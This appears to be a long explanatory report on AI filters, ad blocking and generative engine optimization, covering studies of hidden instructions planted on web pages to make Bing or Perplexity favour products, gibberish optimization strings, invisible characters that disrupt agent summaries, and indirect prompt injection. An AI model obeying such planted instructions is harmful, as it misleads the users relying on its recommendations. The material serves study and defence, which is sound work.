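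The obvious defence is to retrain the detector on the altered pictures, which had worked well for Hotmail. But Hotmail kept its filter on its own servers, while an ad blocker's developers have to send each new version to every user, including the publishers. Tramèr and colleagues argued that retraining takes more effort than making a new attack and probably doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Keeping the code secret would help only partly, because attackers can study a hidden model's outputs and build an imitation. Even a blocker that could detect altered pictures could not distinguish disguised ads from harmless bait.

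Tramèr and colleagues concluded that perceptual ad blocking would replace one arms race with another, with the blockers starting at a disadvantage. Their tests support the claim that the detectors of 2018 were easy to fool, but they don't show that publishers would bother to fool them. Most blockers still relied on filter lists, which Facebook could get past by changing its code. Eyeo has since said that machine-learning filters are harder to circumvent. That may well be true for an advertiser who only knows how to change an address, but it doesn't address the attackers Tramèr and colleagues considered, who knew much more.

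### Language models as ad blockers

Newer models can judge a page without special training in ads, but results so far are mixed. *XBIDetective* (2025), a study of web pages that look different in different browsers, asked a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, whether an advertisement was present. The model found 90% of the ads, but 30% of the cases it flagged contained none. After extra training on 88 bug reports, it found 98%, with slightly more false alarms. A version that reasoned before answering found only 76%. These error rates would be far too high for a blocker that removes whatever it flags.

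Some ads are also hard to recognise by sight. *MANA* (2026), a study of ads in phone apps, found that a detector that looked only at the current screen did fairly well on pop-ups but poorly on custom-made ads without obvious visual signs. The study's own system, an AI agent that explores apps by interacting with them, found an ad that one QR code app had hidden behind its "Scan" button.

An ad inside a chatbot's answer may have no visual sign that it is an ad. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, took real answers from AI search services and had language models write promotions into some of them. They trained several detectors on these ads, then wrote new ads for the same products in different styles, some with newer language models. The hardest to detect were generally those that mentioned a product subtly and gave a sober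 reason to buy it, such as a low price.

| Detector | Ads found in the original style | Lowest share found in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, judging each word in context | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, judging which words occur | 91.4% | 43.0% |

ModernBERT, a language model that analyses text but doesn't write it, wrongly flagged about 10 of 4,316 answers without ads. The random forest, a simpler program that needs much less computing power, wrongly flagged about 230. Heineking and colleagues included it because an ad blocker may have to run on a phone. ModernBERT was less good at finding exactly where an ad began and ended, so a blocker based on it might leave part of the ad or delete part of the answer.

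These results are much more encouraging for blockers than those of Tramèr and colleagues, but the attackers were much weaker. The simulated advertisers changed their style but didn't use the detector to choose their wording. A real advertiser could download the detector and have a language model rewrite the ad until it passed. Bowers thought he could write a program like this for spammers in three weeks, and it is now easy to build. The 98.8% shows that ModernBERT can cope with a change of style, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do against an advertiser trying to beat it.

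### Which premises hold for an AI filter

The user does not control every AI filter. Gmail's summaries run on Google's servers, where a sender's code cannot inspect them, so a sender is less likely to detect the filter than a website that runs a script on the page. But the user cannot inspect or change the summaries either. Bouncer, a browser extension, better fits the technical premise of Storey and colleagues, though it depends on what the browser maker allows.

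Producers can inspect some models but not others. Anyone can download Qwen 3.5 4B, the model that Imbue chose for Bouncer, and test posts on it. They would still have to guess the user's rule, which Tramèr's publishers did not have to do. Models that companies keep on their own servers seem considerably harder to attack with altered images, at least with the method tested in *PrivMark* (2026). The researchers used an open model to compute image changes meant to stop vision-language models from revealing private information, then tried the changes on other models. On the best open target, the changes beat random noise of the same strength by 35.9 percentage points, but on three closed commercial models the advantage was only 2.6 to 7.1 points. Such attacks are not obsolete, though. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes their use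 against AI agents that operate a browser.

Speed matters less for some AI filters than it did for ad blockers. An email filter can run before the user opens the inbox, and people will wait a while for a search agent to recommend a dehumidifier, but Bouncer has to keep up with someone scrolling. The screenshot detector that Tramèr and colleagues built could process one or two pages a second on an ordinary computer, and Percival added less than 200 milliseconds to the time a page took to appear. Large models can be much slower. *EAA* (2026), a study of AI agents for laboratory microscopes, found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed over 30 seconds to locate a mark in an image precisely. Recognising an ad should require less precision, but at that speed a feed with 40 pictures would take 20 minutes.

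Small models and text are also cheaper to use. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models that check whether material is suitable to advertise beside. The compact models were as accurate as the larger ones and much cheaper, and images accounted for most of the cost. A filter that checks a page's text and processes images only when necessary should therefore be cheaper to run, but it will miss an ad whose label appears only in an image.

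The premise about labels holds only for paid persuasion, and even there advertisers often follow the law badly. For *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) visited 450 news websites to study advertorials, which are ads written to look like articles. About one in three sites carried ads leading to advertorials with signs of deception, such as invented testimonials. These pages often had a short label at the top, but the typical disclaimer explaining that the page was an ad came 96% of the way down. In 42% of cases, the disclaimer's contrast with its background was below the accepted minimum for readable text.

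Facebook kept its label visible to people but hid it from programs. The advertorials print theirs in pale grey at the bottom of the page, where people may miss it, but a language model that receives the page's full text can read it as easily as a headline. That should make advertorials easier for an AI filter to catch, and the filter could warn the user before they read the article. But a manufacturer that praises its own dehumidifier on its own website doesn't need to add a label, so an AI filter has to judge that page without one.

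## 2018–2026: Websites and browser makers restrict what filters can reach

A disguised ad still reaches the reader's computer, where a better filter may recognise it. But no filter can work if the browser no longer lets it act or the website withholds the page. Browser makers, video sites, newspapers and shops have all restricted filters in one of these ways, some to protect their advertising and others to protect their work or customers.

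### What Chrome's extensions lost

Every Chrome extension has a manifest, a file that lists its parts and the permissions it needs. Under version 2 of the manifest rules, an ad blocker could use a feature called webRequest. Whenever a page tried to load a file, Chrome held the request and passed its details to the extension, whose own code decided whether to cancel the request.

Google began planning Manifest V3 in 2018. A V3 extension gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. The extension can still observe requests, but its code can no longer block them. A simple rule that blocks everything from adzerk.net works as before, but a blocker can no longer block requests using criteria that Google's rule format doesn't support.

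Google also limited the number of rules each extension could use. Its first proposal allowed 30,000, but EasyList alone had about 39,000 blocking and exception rules in 2018. After complaints, Google added 300,000 more for a user's extensions to share.

Google's stated reasons were security and performance, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). A malicious extension could abuse the same broad powers that blockers used, and a browser can check fixed rules faster than it can run each extension's code. Critics replied that malicious extensions mostly spy on users, which V3 still allows, and that Google earns most of its money from advertising. The point about spying is a good one, but V3 does stop extensions from downloading new code after Google has reviewed them. Firefox adopted V3 in a form meant to preserve ad blocking (*Manifest V3 Unveiled*, 2024), so a browser maker could adopt most of the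 changes without weakening blockers.

V3 seems to have done little damage to ad blocking on ordinary websites. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular ad blockers and found no statistically significant loss in their ability to block ads or trackers. But a comparison like this mostly tests existing rules. V3 could weaken blocking more on a site that changes its ads every few days, as Facebook did in 2017. uBlock Origin Lite, a V3 blocker, comes with its filter lists built in, so users may not get a new rule until the extension is updated.

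Google had planned to make the switch in early 2023 but delayed it. For a while, users could restore V2 through hidden settings, but in June 2026 Chrome was reportedly removing those too (Gangwar 2026, *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker*). The original uBlock Origin got its last stable Chrome release in August (Keverenge 2026, *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls*). On 31 August, Google removed all remaining V2 extensions from the Chrome Web Store (Tsai 2026, *Dropping Manifest V2 Extensions*). Anyone who wants the older kind of blocker now has to use another browser, such as Firefox.

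Manifest V3 removed some of the privileges that had led Storey and colleagues to expect users to win. AI filters such as Bouncer have lost little so far because they hide posts after the page has loaded them, and V3 still lets extensions change a page.

### Ads inside the video

Google also owns YouTube, but most of YouTube's measures work in any browser. In 2023 YouTube began warning people with ad blockers that they were breaking its terms of service, and it stopped playing videos for some who ignored the warning. Those users could allow ads or pay for YouTube Premium. Ad-blocker developers found ways to avoid detection and YouTube changed its scripts, much as news sites had done years earlier.

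YouTube has also tested ads that are harder to remove. Its player normally receives a list of ads along with the video and fetches each ad separately, so a blocker can delete the list or cancel the requests. In June 2024, the developer of the SponsorBlock extension reported that YouTube was testing inserting ads into the video on its servers. The player then receives both as one stream from the same address, so a rule that blocked the ad would also block the video.

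SponsorBlock skips the parts of a video in which the presenter promotes a sponsor, using times that other viewers submitted. Suppose viewers marked a mattress promotion from 5:00 to 6:00. If YouTube inserts a 30-second ad into the video at the two-minute mark, the promotion starts at 5:30. For someone who gets a 15-second ad, it starts at 5:15, so the shared times are wrong for both viewers.

The player needs data on when an ad is running so that it can show a countdown or a link to the advertiser, and a blocker can still look for that data. A perceptual blocker might also recognise the ad from its pictures and sound. But the server can withhold the rest of the video until 30 seconds have passed, so the viewer has to wait even if the blocker mutes the ad and covers the screen.

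### Keeping out AI crawlers

An AI filter that searches the web can only use the pages that websites send it. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages automatically, what they may visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore the file. The file also has to name the crawlers it refuses. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training material and a different program to open pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them, so a publisher can refuse one and admit the other.

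A website can go further and have its server reject the crawler. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in 2024. But the server has to recognise a crawler to reject it, and a crawler can pose as an ordinary browser, much as spammers could once put any name in the "From" line. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth lets operators sign their crawlers' requests, somewhat as DKIM lets senders sign emails.

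A site that can identify a crawler can also charge its operator for access. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a scheme called pay per crawl, in which the server answers a crawler's request with a price and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. The crawler's operator pays the website, whereas under Adblock Plus's paid exemptions, websites paid the filter's maker.

Charging by the page would also give the makers of search agents a reason to have them read fewer pages. At one cent a page, an agent that opens 12 pages per question would cost its maker $120,000 for every million questions. Manufacturers will let agents read their brochures for free, so agents could end up relying more on promotional material.

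### What happened to publishers that blocked

Many publishers block AI crawlers because they fear losing readers to chatbots. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) studied visits to 30 large news sites, including CNN, the BBC and *The New York Times*. They used archived robots.txt files to find the week when each site first refused an AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites did so, mostly from mid-2023 onwards.

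The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in visits at a site that has blocked AI crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that have not. If visits fall by 10% at the blocking site and 3% at the others, the estimated effect of blocking is a loss of about 7%. The comparison removes any trend that affects all the sites equally, but it assumes that without blocking, visits would have changed at the same rate at all of them.

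The table shows the estimated effect over the first six weeks in three sets of traffic data, converted to percentages.

| Source of traffic data | Change in weekly visits | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

Comscore recorded the browsing of real households, so missing crawlers alone can't explain the fall in its data. But Comscore's interval is the widest, and only SimilarWeb's excludes zero.

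Several checks support the result. Before they blocked, the sites had not been losing visits faster than the others, and 19 of the 24 made no other changes to their robots.txt files around that time. Zhao and Berman also ran three placebo tests, each with 50 sets of randomly chosen blocking dates. In two of the tests, none of the random sets produced as large a fall as the real dates.

Other results are less convincing. When Zhao and Berman compared each site with a weighted mix of others, the intervals around the estimated effect included zero for all three data sources. When measured over a longer period, the effect became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. For news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, the estimate was slightly positive.

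Zhao and Berman's explanation is also doubtful. They think chatbots probably mentioned publishers that blocked AI crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a crawler removes nothing from a model that has already been trained, and AI services were sending publishers very few readers at the time. A 7% loss within six weeks seems too large and too sudden for fewer mentions to be the main cause. Only six sites in the study never blocked crawlers, so an unrelated difference between the groups could have produced the loss. The study is decent evidence that blocking didn't bring readers back, but weak evidence that it caused the 7% loss.

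The main analysis also stops before May 2024, when Google began putting AI summaries in its search results, so being left out of AI answers may hurt a publisher more now.

Publishers also changed their pages after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The number of buttons, forms and other interactive elements on the 30 news sites rose by 68% relative to large retailers, with no sign that the sites were publishing more text. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards material that language models can't easily copy. Advertising and tracking components rose by 50% on the same measure, so publishers may also have been trying to earn more from each visit. A filter that reads only a page's text will miss whatever publishers put in interactive features.

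### Amazon and its customers' agents

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser whose assistant can find and buy items on Amazon for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise products like Comet. Perplexity declined to have the assistant send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

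In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding the agent and of putting customers' passwords and payment details at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (a federal anti-hacking law) and a similar California law.

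Perplexity answered that its users, not the company, were accessing Amazon's servers. It also argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon's password-protected pages while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, joined the digital rights group EFF in supporting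 Perplexity (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order, largely because of where the agent runs. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity and gets back instructions for navigating the shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explained that only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn people who use agents into criminals.

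The judges contrasted Comet with an earlier case in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. A search agent that uses an AI company's servers to fetch pages may be closer to that case, so the ruling might not protect it.

In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the full court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August decision covered only the anti-hacking laws, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

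Amazon has since turned to contract law. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, with a notice that unauthorised agents violated conditions its customers had accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

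Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Its request that agents identify themselves is reasonable as a security measure, because otherwise it may struggle to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password. But identification also makes it easy for Amazon to block agents that ignore its ads or compare its prices with those of other shops.

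Relying on contracts also shifts legal risk towards users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked how the ruling affected Perplexity's users, since Amazon might be able to sue them instead. He thought websites needed some power to keep out hostile visitors but expected them to claim more than they needed.

### Text that spoils when an agent shortens it

A publisher who can't block an agent may still be able to disrupt how it processes an article. Agents that read many long pages often have a language model shorten them first. In *Out of Sight*, Wang (2026) proposed adding invisible characters to an article to disrupt this step. The article looks almost the same to a person, but the shortened version may lose important facts or turn into repetitive nonsense.

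Wang's system, CAPE, first looks for disruptive sequences using an open model that it can inspect. It then recombines and alters the best sequences to suit a closed model, which it can test only by submitting text. Since such tests are limited, a third program predicts which sequences are worth trying.

CAPE increased the loss of information by up to 75.8% over the best earlier method. In Wang's tests with LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, it reduced the accuracy of later work by up to 59.7%. Both figures are maximums, and Wang assumed that the agent would pass the text on without cleaning it. An agent's maker who knew about the trick could have the agent read a screenshot instead, or strip out most invisible characters, though some languages, such as Persian, need a few of them. CAPE would probably stop working soon after many publishers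 adopted it.

CAPE would also harm some legitimate readers. It cannot distinguish a company that copies articles without permission from a subscriber whose assistant is summarising an article she has paid for. Screen readers might have trouble with the hidden characters, as they did with Facebook's "Sponsored" label. If a site refuses an agent outright, the agent can tell its user that it couldn't open the page. But an agent given a spoiled article could write a fluent summary that leaves out the most important fact, and the agent and the user might both miss the omission.

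### What a filter can judge without the closed pages

News sites are much more likely than shops to refuse AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman put the share at just below 60% for the 500 largest news sites and below 10% for the largest retailers. Suppose a search agent looking for a dehumidifier finds 40 relevant pages from newspapers and magazines and 60 from manufacturers and shops. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second refuse to let it in, it is left with:

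- Newspapers and magazines: 40 × 0.4 = 16
- Manufacturers and shops: 60 × 0.9 = 54

The journalists' share of what the agent reads falls from 40% to 23%, and most of what it can still read comes from companies that want to sell her a dehumidifier. The real drop may be smaller, because a site that refuses a training crawler may still admit search agents.

Blocks on crawlers have much less effect on filters that work on material the user has already received. Gmail can still sort a newspaper's newsletter, and Bouncer can still hide a post. An assistant in the user's browser may be able to read an article she has opened with her own subscription.

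A search agent that runs on a company's servers can't do that. It may have to rely on the headline, a short extract or accounts of the article on other pages. For example, it may find that three manufacturers quote the same magazine's test of dehumidifiers, but it can't check whether the magazine preferred a fourth manufacturer's model.

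## 2022–2025: Producers start writing for language models

The manufacturers and shops that still admit search agents have good reason to write their pages for those agents, as websites did for search engines. Early engines looked for the words in a query, so spammers filled their pages with popular keywords that visitors couldn't see. Google then began ranking pages by the number and quality of the sites that linked to them, so spammers built link farms, groups of sites that exist only to supply links. According to Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), a rumour that Google rewarded time spent on a page also led honest writers to pad their articles, which may be why so many online recipes begin with reminiscences.

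The essay, by Bruce Schneier and Judith Donath, predicted that companies would soon hire consultants to influence language models in the same way. The computer scientist Mark Riedl had already shown in 2023 that such influence was possible. He hid a note to Bing's language model on his website, and Bing began describing him as an expert on time travel.

### How a page gets into an answer

When someone asks a chat assistant to recommend a dehumidifier, the model first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it sends one or more queries to a search engine and gets back a list of results, each with an address, a title, a short extract and sometimes the page's full text. Another program may reorder the list and keep only the best few. The model reads those, perhaps searches again, and writes an answer that cites some of them.

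A manufacturer can try to influence every step. It can advertise its brand so that people ask for it by name, and use the words buyers are likely to search for to help the search engine find its page. It can put its main claim in the title or the extract, in case the model reads no further. It can also fill the page with easily quoted facts, praise, or instructions to the model.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, expresses the chance that an answer cites a page as a product:

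P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved, given a search) × P(cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the model runs a search for 80% of questions about dehumidifiers, retrieves the manufacturer's page in 25% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the times it retrieves it.

- Before any rewriting: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 4.0%
- After a rewrite that the model likes better: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.28 = 5.6%
- If the rewrite also makes the page harder to find: 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.28 = 3.4%

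*SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested rewritten pages in a complete search system with 171,003 documents. Martinez reports that rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6% less likely to end up in the answer. Most other experiments, including the first ones, gave the model the page directly, so they measured only how the model used a page it already had.

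### Rewriting pages for GPT-3.5

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term generative engine optimization (GEO) for writing or altering pages so that AI systems cite or favour them in answers. For each of 1,000 test queries, they took Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write answers that cited them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answers again.

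They measured a page's visibility by adding up the words in every sentence that cited it, with more weight for earlier sentences:

visibility = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position / number of sentences)) / words in answer

A word in the last sentence counts about 40% as much as a word in the first. The researchers scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100. The table shows the chosen page's average score after some of the changes.

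| Change to the page | Visibility |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3 |
| More keywords from the query | 17.7 |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 |
| References to sources | 24.6 |
| Smoother prose | 24.7 |
| Statistics | 25.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 |

Stuffing a page with keywords, an old search spam trick, lowered its visibility. Adding quotations raised visibility by 41%, and marketers have since promised that GEO in general brings 40% more visibility. On Perplexity's AI search engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. But Martinez points out that the researchers uploaded those texts as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them, and that they didn't measure clicks or sales.

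Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the page Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility on average, and the top-ranked page lost 30.3%. They hoped GEO would help small websites compete with large ones, but it could do so only if the small site is already among the few pages the model reads.

### Text that makes sense only to the model

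Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, tested text that no human reader would find persuasive. They gave Llama-2, a model that anyone can download, descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked it for an affordable one. It almost never recommended a machine that cost $199. They then added a string of placeholder symbols to that machine's description and used a program to replace the symbols piece by piece, choosing replacements that made the model more likely to list the machine first. Within 100 rounds the machine came first, although the finished string was mostly gibberish.

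The string's effect depended heavily on the order of the products. When the researchers shuffled the list, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of 200 trials and made no difference in nearly all the others. With the list shuffled, a string for an $89 machine, which usually came second without one, lowered its rank about as often as it raised it. Shuffling the list during the search produced more reliable strings. Like Tramèr's attacks on ad detectors, the method needs a copy of the model, although similar strings have sometimes worked on models the attacker couldn't download.

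### When rivals attack too

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested the live versions of Perplexity and Bing Copilot. They published 50 web pages about fictitious cameras, books and news sites, and hid instructions to recommend the product on some of the pages. When a fictitious camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time. With hidden instructions, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

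The researchers had to name their own website in these requests, because their new pages would not have ranked highly in an ordinary search. They also ran a test without naming the website. In a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, they claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. Both assistants repeated the claim and often did not cite the laboratory's main website.

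In another experiment, the researchers varied how many of four competing products used an attack. A seller did better by attacking than by staying honest, whatever the others did. But when all four attacked, each got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, which Perplexity offered as an option, often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies make similar dehumidifiers, and an assistant recommends them at these rates:

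| | B stays honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stays honest | A 50%, B 50% | A 10%, B 80% |
| A attacks | A 80%, B 10% | A 25%, B 25% |

By attacking, A can go from 50% to 80% if B is honest, and from 10% to 25% if B attacks. B has the same choice, so both attack and each ends up at 25%, instead of the 50% each would have had if both had stayed honest.

The dilemma disappears if attacks stop working or if the assistant drops every product whose seller attacks. Hidden instructions now work much less often. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions in search results succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on average across 13 newer models. But Nestaas and colleagues also found that wildly exaggerated claims about plugins, which are outside tools an assistant can choose to use, worked without any instructions.

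Punishing attackers is also difficult, because the attack doesn't have to be on the seller's own page. In one test, a separate page told Bing to cite a particular news site and ignore the others. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases, Bing didn't mention the page that contained the instructions. If assistants punished the product that an attack favours, a seller could get a rival's product removed by planting a clumsy attack that favours it.

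### What later tests found

Ordinary rewriting looked much less effective once researchers tested it more widely. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of rewriting in six domains, including retail products, video games and news, and measured whether the model cited the page earlier in its answer. Only 3 of the 54 combinations produced a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

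For retail products, the best method was adding a summary at the top of the description, which moved a product up 0.36 places on average. Putting the original description first in the material the model read moved it up 2.77 places. A seller would therefore gain much more from ordinary search engine optimization, which gets a page to the top of the results. The benefit of rewriting also shrank towards zero as more sellers did it. Apart from the cost of rewriting, sellers ended up roughly where they started, whereas hidden instructions had left them all worse off.

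Puerto and colleagues explained the difference from the 2023 results by noting that a page can take up more of an answer without appearing earlier in it. This probably explains only part of the difference, because adding quotations to a page also raised Aggarwal's separate score for position by about 41%. The two studies also used different models.

Programs that repeatedly test and revise their text do far better than those that rewrite it once. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and put six versions of each brand's product on a public website. All six had the same specifications and almost the same price. One kept its original text, and the other five were each rewritten with a different method. One method, CORE, has a model rank the products, revises the text if its own product loses, and tries again. In the last rounds, it used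 rankings from ChatGPT itself. The table shows how often each assistant ranked CORE's version or the original first. Picking at random would put each version first 16.7% of the time.

| Assistant | CORE's version first | Original first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 76.3% | 2.5% |
| Grok in Expert mode | 67.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 66.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.6% | 44.9% |

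Claude received the text directly, and the other three opened the live pages from addresses the researchers supplied, so none of them had to find the pages through a general web search. The order of the links also strongly affected the results. In a run with equal prices, CORE won 82.5% of the time on Gemini when the links were in random order, but less than 30% in either of two fixed orders.

CORE works much like the spam-rewording program that Bowers sketched in 2002. All six versions described the same product, so a shopper gained nothing from CORE's success.

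### Helping the reader or only moving the model

Some changes help readers and models alike. A page that gives a dehumidifier's noise level and the size of room it can dry, with a link to an independent test, is better for both. A string of gibberish or a hidden instruction helps only the seller. Martinez proposes four tests for the cases in between:

- The facts and qualifications on the page are still true.
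- Readers can verify its statistics, reviews and references.
- The text informs the user and doesn't give the model hidden commands.
- The seller discloses its commercial interest and describes competitors fairly.

These tests are hard to apply to statistics. One of Aggarwal's examples was a passage about robots disrupting people's work. The rewrite added a "staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots over the past decade, a figure that was not in the original, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Kong and colleagues used the same method with a prompt that allowed hypothetical data. Their checking program flagged all 80 of the resulting product descriptions for unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A genuine test result would look the same on the page but would help a buyer.

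The program flagged just one of CORE's descriptions, but it checked only numbers and skipped the customer reviews, which all five methods had also rewritten. A real shop that did this would be attributing words to its customers that they didn't write.

Matching a page to likely questions is another unclear case. Nestaas and colleagues gave the example of a shop that claims to sell the "best and cheapest smartphones" because it expects people to search for those words. Search engines have long encouraged websites to use their customers' words. Whether this is manipulation depends on whether the claim is true, which the model may be unable to check.

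*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against pages rewritten to appeal to the model without changing any facts. Fact-checking doesn't catch these rewrites, and a filter that penalised statistics and references would also penalise good pages. The researchers trained a ranking program to prefer original pages to rewritten copies, and gave the answering model written advice based on earlier successes and failures. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the attack success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, and the system still used benign pages 94.12% as much as it had without the defence.

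In these figures, a rewritten page counts as an attack even if everything on it is true. A small manufacturer that hires someone to make its page clearer could lose its place in the answer. That would count as a success here, even though it would be a false positive for a shopper who wanted the machine.

### What a rewrite costs

In 2003, Graham thought spammers would need AI to rephrase their messages in innocent language. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) warned that language models could also make content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, effective and cheap.

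Even very cheap rewriting can be too expensive for bulk spam. The Storm botnet's pharmacy emails earned $7.86 per million. If a model charged a hundredth of a cent to rewrite each message, rewriting a million would cost $100.

- Cost of rewriting all million messages: 1,000,000 × $0.0001 = $100
- Number of rewrites that $7.86 would buy: 78,600
- Recipients per version: 1,000,000 / 78,600 ≈ 13

The spammer would have to send each version to at least 13 people, and would have no money left for anything else. A phisher who steals $500 from one recipient in 10,000 makes $50,000 per million messages and can easily afford a different text for each recipient. Cheap rewriting should therefore help targeted fraud much more than pharmacy spam.

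Rewording an email doesn't improve the record of the sender's domain or remove its link from a blocklist, so mail providers can rely more on those signals as the text becomes less informative. Search agents are easier targets in one respect. Graham expected that a sales pitch bland enough to pass a spam filter would attract few buyers, but a page written for a search agent doesn't have to persuade buyers, because the assistant recommends the product in its own words.

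*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) measured how often inexpensively rewritten web pages mislead language models. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five sources in two ways, once keeping the facts and once inserting a false claim. When three open models read the false version along with the other four sources, the attack success rate averaged 55.7%, with hedged answers counted as half a success. Three standard safety filters reduced that rate by at most 5.7% in relative terms. The filters look mainly for harmful content or answers that the sources don't support, but the altered pages were harmless in tone and supported the false claim. With one of the models, a filter blocked 4.86% of the answers based on clean sources and 3.24% of those based on the altered ones.

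Only 26.9% of the false rewrites passed the researchers' quality check, compared with 59.7% of the faithful ones. A convincing false page seems harder to write than a convincing true one, but an attacker can generate four drafts and discard three at almost no cost.

Easy rewriting helps filter makers too. Zheng and colleagues used model-written pages to train a small detector, which reduced the attack success rate by 47.6%, to about 29%, and barely affected the quality of the answers. It worked even better on pages written by GPT 5.5. But neither model had tested its drafts on the detector before submitting them, as CORE tested its drafts on ChatGPT's rankings. Easy rewriting therefore probably favours the producer when a filter judges only the text. Search engines can also consider where a page comes from and which sites link to it. Zheng and colleagues cite a finding that the retrieval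 stage stops 98.2% of traditional search spam, while text aimed at the language model can still get through.

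## 2025–2026: Hidden instructions to assistants on live websites and in email

Some sellers rewrite their pages to make search agents more likely to favor them. Other people use indirect prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the model in the text it reads. Riedl's note to Bing was an early, harmless example. By 2026 researchers were finding such instructions on thousands of ordinary web pages, and in emails, job applications and court filings.

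### How a web page can give orders

Suppose the office worker in Chicago asks her assistant to compare three dehumidifiers. The assistant's software gives the model one long text containing the developer's rules, then her question, then the contents of three product pages. The software can mark where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently. It has only been trained to follow instructions from the developer and the user, and to use the pages as information. If one page contains a line telling AI systems to recommend its machine and ignore the others, the model may treat that line as part of her request.

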